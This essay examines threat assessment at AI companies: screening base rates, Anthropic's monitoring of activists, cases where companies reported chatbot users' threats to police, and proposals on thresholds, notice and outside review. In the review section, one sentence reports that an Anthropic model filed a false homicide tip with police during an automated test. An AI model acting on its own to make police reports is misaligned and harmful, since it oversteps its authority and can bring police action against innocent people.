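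The next step is triage, which means deciding quickly whether anyone is in immediate danger and whether the case needs more work. The man had named a place and a weapon, but he was well over a thousand miles away and seemed to want his money more than he wanted to hurt anyone. Without signs that he was travelling, the case would not be an emergency, but it would still justify a closer look.

The team tries to learn what he has done, as opposed to what he has said. It checks whether he owns a pistol, whether he has written before and is getting angrier, and whether he has recently lost a job or a marriage. People who know him may be able to say whether he often talks like this. Under the Secret Service guide, the team also considers what might make an attack more or less likely, which helps it decide what to do.

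Management means reducing the danger and then checking whether the measures worked. Somebody could call the man and sort out his refund. Local police could visit him, and the company could give its office guards his photograph. A team should start with the gentlest measure that is likely to be enough, since a heavy-handed response can give an angry person a new grievance. It should also close the file when the danger has passed. Anthropic reported the man to the police, and the outcome is not public.

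### How well has anyone tested the tools?

Anthropic's advertisement names WAVR-21, a guide to assessing violence in workplaces, and TRAP-18, which is more relevant to political attacks. The forensic psychologist J. Reid Meloy drew up TRAP-18, which lists eight warning behaviours and ten longer-lasting characteristics. The warning behaviours include planning an attack, and five of the eight are ones that Meloy's team had found more common among school shooters. The characteristics include moral outrage combined with a personal grievance, dependence on an online community, a thwarted career and mental disorder.

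An assessor marks each item as present, absent or unknown. A single warning behaviour is enough to justify actively managing a case, while a cluster of the longer-lasting characteristics justifies only continued monitoring. The tool has no cutoff score above which a person counts as dangerous.

In *The Lone-Actor Terrorist and the TRAP-18*, Meloy and Gill (2016) applied the instrument to 111 lone-actor terrorists and found that about 70 percent showed at least half of its items. Like the studies of leakage, this one had no comparison group of non-violent people. In 2019, Meloy and colleagues compared 33 North American attackers with 23 people who had worried the security services but had not attacked. Several warning behaviours, including planning and a sense of last resort, were more common among the attackers.

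That comparison is encouraging, but it covers only 56 people. Much more is also known about the attackers, because police and reporters investigate their lives after a killing. Nobody has shown that TRAP-18 can pick out attackers in advance from a large group of people. Testing this would be very hard, since a study might have to follow many thousands of people to include one attack.

The longer-lasting characteristics would be a poor guide to which opponents of AI might turn violent. A committed activist who left a good job to campaign for a pause, feels outraged at AI companies, and spends every evening on a Discord server with people who agree could match four or five of them. Companies that use the tool should give nearly all the weight to the warning behaviours.

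### One attacker among 100,000 angry people

Suppose 100,000 people post angrily about AI companies and one of them will attack. A program screens the posts and correctly classifies 99 percent of attackers and 99 percent of everyone else. It will almost certainly flag the attacker, but it will also flag about 1,000 innocent people. A flagged person therefore has roughly a one in 1,000 chance of being the attacker. If each inquiry took ten hours, the inquiries would take about 10,000 hours in total, or around five years of work for one analyst.

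More accurate software would still flag mostly innocent people. A program that correctly cleared 99.9 percent of innocent people would flag 100 out of every 100,000. It would have to clear 99.999 percent before a flagged person was as likely as not to be the attacker, and no method of judging violent intent is close to that accurate.

A second test, also 99 percent accurate, would cut the 1,000 people to about ten, but only if the two tests make unrelated mistakes. If the program flagged a man for a dark joke, an analyst who reads the same joke may well make the same mistake. Other kinds of information, such as whether he has bought a weapon or travelled to the city, are much more useful than a second reading of his posts.

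Screening fewer people also helps. If 200 of the 100,000 have named a target and said that they own a weapon, and the attacker is among them, the same 99 percent test would flag him and about two innocent people. The test is no more accurate, but the company has chosen whom to screen by what they say they are doing instead of how angry they are. This approach would miss an attacker who never mentions a target, and the Secret Service's research suggests that there are many such attackers.

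The harm from a false alarm also depends on the response. Reading a few more of a stranger's public posts hardly affects him, but a police search of his home could be one of the worst experiences of his life. Weak evidence can therefore justify reading the posts but not searching the home.

### Anthropic's monitoring of activists

In September 2026, Daniel Boguslaw reported in *The American Prospect* that Anthropic was building an extensive system to monitor activists opposed to rapid AI development. His evidence came from job advertisements and a podcast interview with two of the company's security managers.

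In the interview, one manager said Samdesk, a firm Anthropic pays to detect risks, had warned that organisers had moved a protest to an earlier time. Anthropic had about an hour's notice and took an executive by another route. Boguslaw also found a job advertisement for an intelligence specialist to track "global threats", which include activism as well as terrorism, crime and the targeting of AI companies by foreign states. Anthropic did not respond to his request for comment.

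Boguslaw calls this a "pre-crime" approach, a term that appears to be his own. The closest thing he quotes from Anthropic is a manager's hope of moving to "predictive and preventative threat engagement and management", which could describe the work of any threat assessment team. Common Dreams then repeated the label in *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows*, which said the advertised job itself would involve a "pre-crime" approach.

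The critics have a stronger case against the word "activism". An analyst told to track activism will track activists, who have no way of learning that a file on them exists or of correcting it. The critics can also fairly point out that Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance. Boguslaw fears a further step, in which the government designates AI as critical infrastructure and officials come to regard the companies' opponents as extremists or terrorists.

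In Anthropic's defence, big companies have long employed people to watch for threats to their buildings and executives, and after the attack on Altman's home an AI company would be negligent not to. Finding out when a demonstration starts is not spying on the demonstrators, and keeping an executive away from a crowd may prevent a confrontation that neither side wants. Nothing in the investigation shows that Anthropic infiltrated a group, kept files on peaceful campaigners or reported any of them to the police.

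Anthropic has told reporters that it follows "concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process", and that it was already following several of the people it reported to the police. That is good evidence of careful selection if it was following 50 people, but hardly any evidence if it was following 50,000. Anthropic has not published the number or said what leads it to follow someone.

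On this evidence, Anthropic is doing ordinary corporate security but defines threats too broadly. This would be easy to fix. The advertisement could have said "violence, threats and break-ins" instead of "activism". For a lawful protest, security staff need to record the time, the place and the likely size of the crowd, but not who is coming. The company could also publish a rule that membership of a group, attendance at a protest or criticism of the company is never enough to make someone a person of interest. Blockades are a harder case because they break the law. A company can reasonably prepare for them and record who trespassed, as long as it does not put people who blocked a doorway in the same category as people who made death threats.

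### The South Korean man and the FBI

On 24 November 2026, a South Korean man in his forties, angry at Claude's answers, typed that he would go to Anthropic's headquarters and blow it up with explosives shipped as cargo. Anthropic sent the messages and his user information to the FBI, which passed the case to South Korean police. They traced his internet address and searched his home near Seoul on 2 December, with a tactical unit standing by, but found no explosives. He said he had been swearing at the AI as a joke, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Narc'd To The FBI After A Korean User Threatened To Bomb* (2026).

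Reports differ about what happened next. The Straits Times' *Police raid South Korean man’s home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* says the police closed the case, while IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Reportedly Alerted FBI After Man Told Claude He Would 'Blow Up'* says they ended the operation at his home but were still considering whether he could face charges. These accounts may both be right, because the officers could have been satisfied that he had no bomb while lawyers still wondered whether a message to a chatbot counts as a threat.

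The search came eight days after the message. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Shares Claude User's Messages and Data With FBI* (2026) reports that, according to police sources, Anthropic contacted the FBI immediately, so most of the delay probably came later. Eight days would have been dangerously slow if the bomb plot had been real. It is not public whether Anthropic sent the rest of the conversation, which might have made it obvious that he was complaining about bad answers.

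If he had emailed the same words to Anthropic, few people would object to a call to the police. But he typed them to a chatbot and may not have expected a person to read them. A threat usually works by frightening somebody, so words that nobody will see are closer to muttering. On the other hand, a man with a real plan may tell a chatbot things he would hide from everyone else, so private conversations could be better evidence of danger than public posts. Both arguments seem sound, so companies should treat such messages as potentially important and check them very carefully before acting.

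Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office* describes several similar cases. According to the arrest report in the Florida case, Anthropic's software scans for threatening content and sends the more serious conversations to human reviewers, who decide whether to tell the police. The table also includes the South Korean case and a case that a company did not report.

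| Conversation | Company | What the user wrote about | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | OpenAI | Gun violence | OpenAI did not tell the police; the user carried out a mass shooting about eight months later |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | Killing his former girlfriend | OpenAI told the FBI; he pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation |
| 11 August 2026 | Anthropic | A shooting at a nearby primary school | The FBI alerted the police, who arrested a man of 22 |
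| 14 August 2026 | Anthropic | Having a rifle and Dario Amodei "in his sights" | Anthropic told the police four days later; no arrest or charge by 4 September |
| 26 September 2026 | Anthropic | Shooting at a sheriff's office, then a new gun | Anthropic told the police; prosecutors charged a woman who said Claude was her diary |
| 24 November 2026 | Anthropic | Bombing Anthropic's headquarters | Anthropic told the FBI; a search found nothing |

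In both cases where Anthropic was the target, the user said he had been joking, and nobody had charged him as of the latest reports. The cases with other targets led to arrests or charges. Two cases are far too few to establish a pattern, but they fit a reasonable worry that a company might well be more nervous about threats against its own staff than about threats against others. When it reads such a threat, the company is the possible victim and the only witness, and it also decides whether to call the police.

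The first row shows the risk of demanding that companies report less. Before the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, OpenAI's safety team had flagged the user, but the conversations fell below the company's threshold for telling the police, according to Business Today's *Florida woman used Claude as a ‘diary’*. British Columbia is now suing OpenAI. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, expects such pressure to push companies towards reporting people who should not be targets, Common Dreams reported. A company can be sued over an attack it failed to report, whereas a mistaken report mainly harms the innocent person whose home the police search.

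### Threshold, notice and outside review

Anthropic has not published the point at which it reports a user, an omission Brinsa (2026) criticizes in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*. Its privacy policy permits disclosure when the company believes in good faith that disclosure is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to a person or property. Its report on government requests uses a narrower test for emergencies, which must involve danger of death or serious physical injury to a person. A user cannot tell from these two documents whether Anthropic would report a threat to smash a window.

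A better threshold would require danger to somebody's life and at least one fact beyond the angry words, such as a weapon the user says he has, a date, a journey or a history of threats. A reviewer would have to read the whole conversation first, and could do without the extra fact only when violence seemed about to happen. The San Francisco man and the Florida woman would both have met this test, because each mentioned a target and a gun. The South Korean man would have been borderline, because he gave a target and a method but no sign that he had explosives. A second reviewer could have decided his case within an hour by reading the messages around the threat.

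This test might still have missed the Tumbler Ridge shooter. A threshold based on specific threats won't catch a user who writes about gun violence for weeks without naming a target. Companies could have a threat assessment specialist review such conversations and decide whether to point the user towards help, keep watching or call the police. Closing the account is the least useful response on its own because, like a ban from a forum, it stops the company from seeing what the user does next.

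When a company calls the police, it should give them enough information to judge the danger. In the San Francisco case, Anthropic told police that a user had threatened to kill everyone at the company but, citing its internal policy, would not show them the messages. The officers therefore had only an alarming summary from the possible victim. Withholding the messages gave the user only limited privacy, since Anthropic had already reported him. A company could send police the threat and the surrounding messages, and withhold everything else unless a judge orders its release.

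An AI company needs to notify users at two points. Before they start typing, it should tell them in plain language that people may read conversations about violence and may report them. After it reports a user, it should tell that user what it sent and to whom, unless investigators ask for a delay. Anthropic generally notifies users when a government requests their data, with exceptions for emergencies, and it could do the same for reports it makes on its own initiative. A notice could enrage somebody who really is dangerous, but a delay of three or six months, which the police could renew, would deal with most of that risk. Advance warning also has a drawback, because someone who uses a chatbot as a diary may stop confiding in it just when a sensible reply could have helped.

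Outsiders currently cannot check whether a company's judgement is good. Anthropic's report on government requests showed no emergency requests in the second half of 2025, but it does not count referrals that the company starts itself. Companies should publish how many conversations people reviewed, how many they reported, and how many of those reports led to a charge, the discovery of a weapon or nothing. They should count threats against the company separately. A small panel, including a threat assessment specialist and a civil liberties lawyer whom the company cannot dismiss, could read a sample of the files every few months. The sample should include cases that the company decided not to report, because otherwise the panel would find only mistaken reports and not missed threats.

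The panel could also check that a named person approved each report. According to Freedom Bunker, one of Anthropic's models filed a false homicide tip with the Philadelphia police during an automated test in July 2026, and the company took 81 days to tell them.

### How police and governments classify anti-AI activity

Police records label several of these incidents with a term that sounds like terrorism. When a man allegedly threatened to skin the children of Anthropic's staff in April 2026, the police categorised it as a "terroristic threat". He told them he had no real wish to hurt anyone, and they did not arrest him. In American state law the term usually covers threats of serious violence whatever their motive, so it can apply to a threat made in a quarrel over a job application. Counting such records as terrorism would greatly exaggerate political violence against AI companies.

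Federal law defines domestic terrorism as crimes dangerous to human life that appear intended to intimidate or coerce a civilian population, or to influence a government by intimidation, coercion or certain violent acts. There is no general federal crime of that name. The label mostly affects which investigators take the case and how long a sentence prosecutors can seek.

In 2020 the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security set out five categories of domestic terrorism: racial or ethnic, anti-government or anti-authority, animal rights or environmental, abortion-related, and everything else. None of them is about technology. Officials could classify an attack on an AI company as anti-authority, environmental or "everything else", depending on which part of the attacker's manifesto they emphasized. An attacker who wanted to prevent human extinction would fit well only under "everything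 else".

A presidential memorandum of September 2025 on political violence listed themes that it described as common among violent extremists, including anti-capitalism and anti-Americanism. It does not mention AI, but some opponents of AI are anti-capitalists, and a list of opinions is a poor way to identify which of them are dangerous.

Britain's definition is wider in one respect. Under the Terrorism Act 2000, serious damage to property can be terrorism if it is meant to influence the government or intimidate the public for an ideological cause. Burning down an empty data centre could therefore qualify even if the fire put nobody's life at risk.

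Boguslaw's fear about critical infrastructure has some basis in what happened to pipeline protesters. Since 2017 several US states have raised the penalties for trespassing at pipelines and similar sites. If a state did the same for AI companies, a person who chained a door shut could face years in prison for an act that got Wynd Kaufmyn 14 days in jail. Designating AI companies as critical infrastructure would not itself make anyone a terrorist, and data centres do need protection from arson. Legislators could raise the penalties for serious damage without changing the law on trespass.

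### Lubrano's four pillars

Lubrano proposes that governments and researchers respond to anti-technology extremism by getting a clear picture of the violence, making critical infrastructure more resilient, protecting potential targets, and containing dangerous extremists while taking lawful critics seriously.

The first measure is inexpensive and uncontroversial. It would mainly produce a database of attacks, which nobody has built yet. The database would be most useful if it also recorded threats that were never carried out.

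Resilience means that power supplies and data centres keep working, or recover quickly, when one part is damaged. It protects the public from blackouts whether the cause is an anarchist, a foreign state or a storm. It may also discourage sabotage by making it pointless. But Lubrano describes two long-standing tracks of anti-technology violence, one against infrastructure and the other against people, and an attacker who sees that burning cables achieves nothing might attack people instead. There is no evidence that this has happened over AI, and the risk doesn't justify leaving a power grid fragile, but it does mean that companies should plan the second and third pillars together.

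The third pillar is in tension with the fourth. Lubrano wants businesses, universities and government agencies to share intelligence about threats. Sharing can connect scattered pieces of information, as it might have done in Moreno-Gama's case, but it also spreads mistakes. If one company wrongly lists a campaigner as dangerous and passes his name to five others and the police, he has up to seven files to correct and does not know about any of them. Companies should share the specific threat with its date and source, never just a name with a label, and should tell every recipient if the case turns out to be harmless.

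In his fourth pillar, Lubrano says little about who decides which critics are lawful. He wants the authorities to contain threats "with the potential for violent escalation", which an anxious official could take to mean nearly any angry movement. But he also warns against treating lawful critics as a security threat, which suggests a narrower reading. Nobody has tested whether that warning holds for opponents of AI, though some research on earlier movements supports it.

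### Does protecting leaders endanger everyone else?

An attacker deterred by an executive's bodyguards might choose someone without protection. Security researchers call this displacement, and it is a reasonable fear here because Lubrano notes that less visible researchers have also received threats. No published case shows an attacker giving up on an AI executive and choosing a junior employee instead. But ordinary people at these companies already face some of the danger. A guard had to stop the man in Anthropic's lobby, and the threat in April was against employees' children. In 2018, a woman angry at YouTube over its treatment of her videos shot and wounded three people at its headquarters before killing herself.

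A company's treatment of its guards is a good test of how seriously it takes protecting staff. Guards are the first people an armed visitor would meet, and a company that relies on them to notice trouble has good reason to keep experienced ones. In 2026 the guards who patrol the offices of OpenAI and Anthropic authorised a strike over pay, which a union leader put at $22 an hour, Boguslaw reports. Anthropic advised its employees to work from home. A full-time guard at that rate earns about $46,000 a year, so the $2.75 million Anthropic spent on Dario Amodei's security in 2025 would pay about 60 guards for a year. This doesn't show that the company spent too much on Amodei, who is far more likely to be a target than any individual guard.

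Hiding company logos will help against a stranger who gets angry on a train, but not against someone who already knows an employee's name. Companies could do more for ordinary staff by basing protection on the threat rather than on rank. A receptionist or researcher who receives a specific threat should get the same assessment as a vice president and, if necessary, the same help at home. Anthropic says it communicates regularly with employees about emerging threats and tells its security team to calm people down instead of detaining them, and both practices are sensible. Employees also need to be able to report a worry about a colleague or relative without accidentally starting a police case.

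### Answering grievances

Some of the people who threatened Anthropic in 2026 had grievances unrelated to the future of humanity. The Oklahoma man wanted a refund and a human being to talk to. The South Korean man disliked Claude's answers. The man who may have been a rejected applicant believed the company had stolen his work. These grievances don't excuse the threats, and no company should pay people for making them. But a complaints line answered by a person would cost far less than a security team, and it might have kept at least the Oklahoma man's complaint from becoming a police matter.

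Anger about jobs or data centres is harder to answer because the complaint is often correct. Ellis and colleagues found that industry leaders who used to warn about mass unemployment had switched to talking about AI's benefits. The new message does not improve people's job prospects. A town that objects to a data centre's noise and water use can negotiate limits on both, and a company that agrees to them removes part of the grievance.

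Fear of extinction leaves less room for compromise, since the most worried campaigners want companies to stop. A company can still address part of that fear by accepting outside audits, publishing the conditions under which it would halt development, and supporting a treaty that also binds its rivals. Amodei wrote in 2026 that the public's negative view of AI is "fundamentally a crisis of trust". If so, promises that outsiders can check should do more good than reassurance. Such promises could matter to a frightened young man who has not yet decided that lawful methods are hopeless, though they may do nothing to persuade a follower of Theodore Kaczynski.

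The evidence that concessions reduce violence comes mostly from the anti-nuclear protests, and the governments that made concessions may have faced calmer movements to begin with. Concessions could also encourage violence if, for example, a company announced a new safety measure the week after an attack and someone concluded that the attack had worked. Companies can avoid this by meeting their lawful critics on a regular schedule, and by neither cancelling meetings nor offering anything new in response to threats.

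AI companies could start by giving protest organisers the phone number of someone on their security team and asking them to call if the time changes or a stranger in the crowd worries them. PauseAI already asks its protesters to report threatening behaviour. With this arrangement, Anthropic would have learned about a rescheduled demonstration from its organisers, who would have known what the company knew about them.
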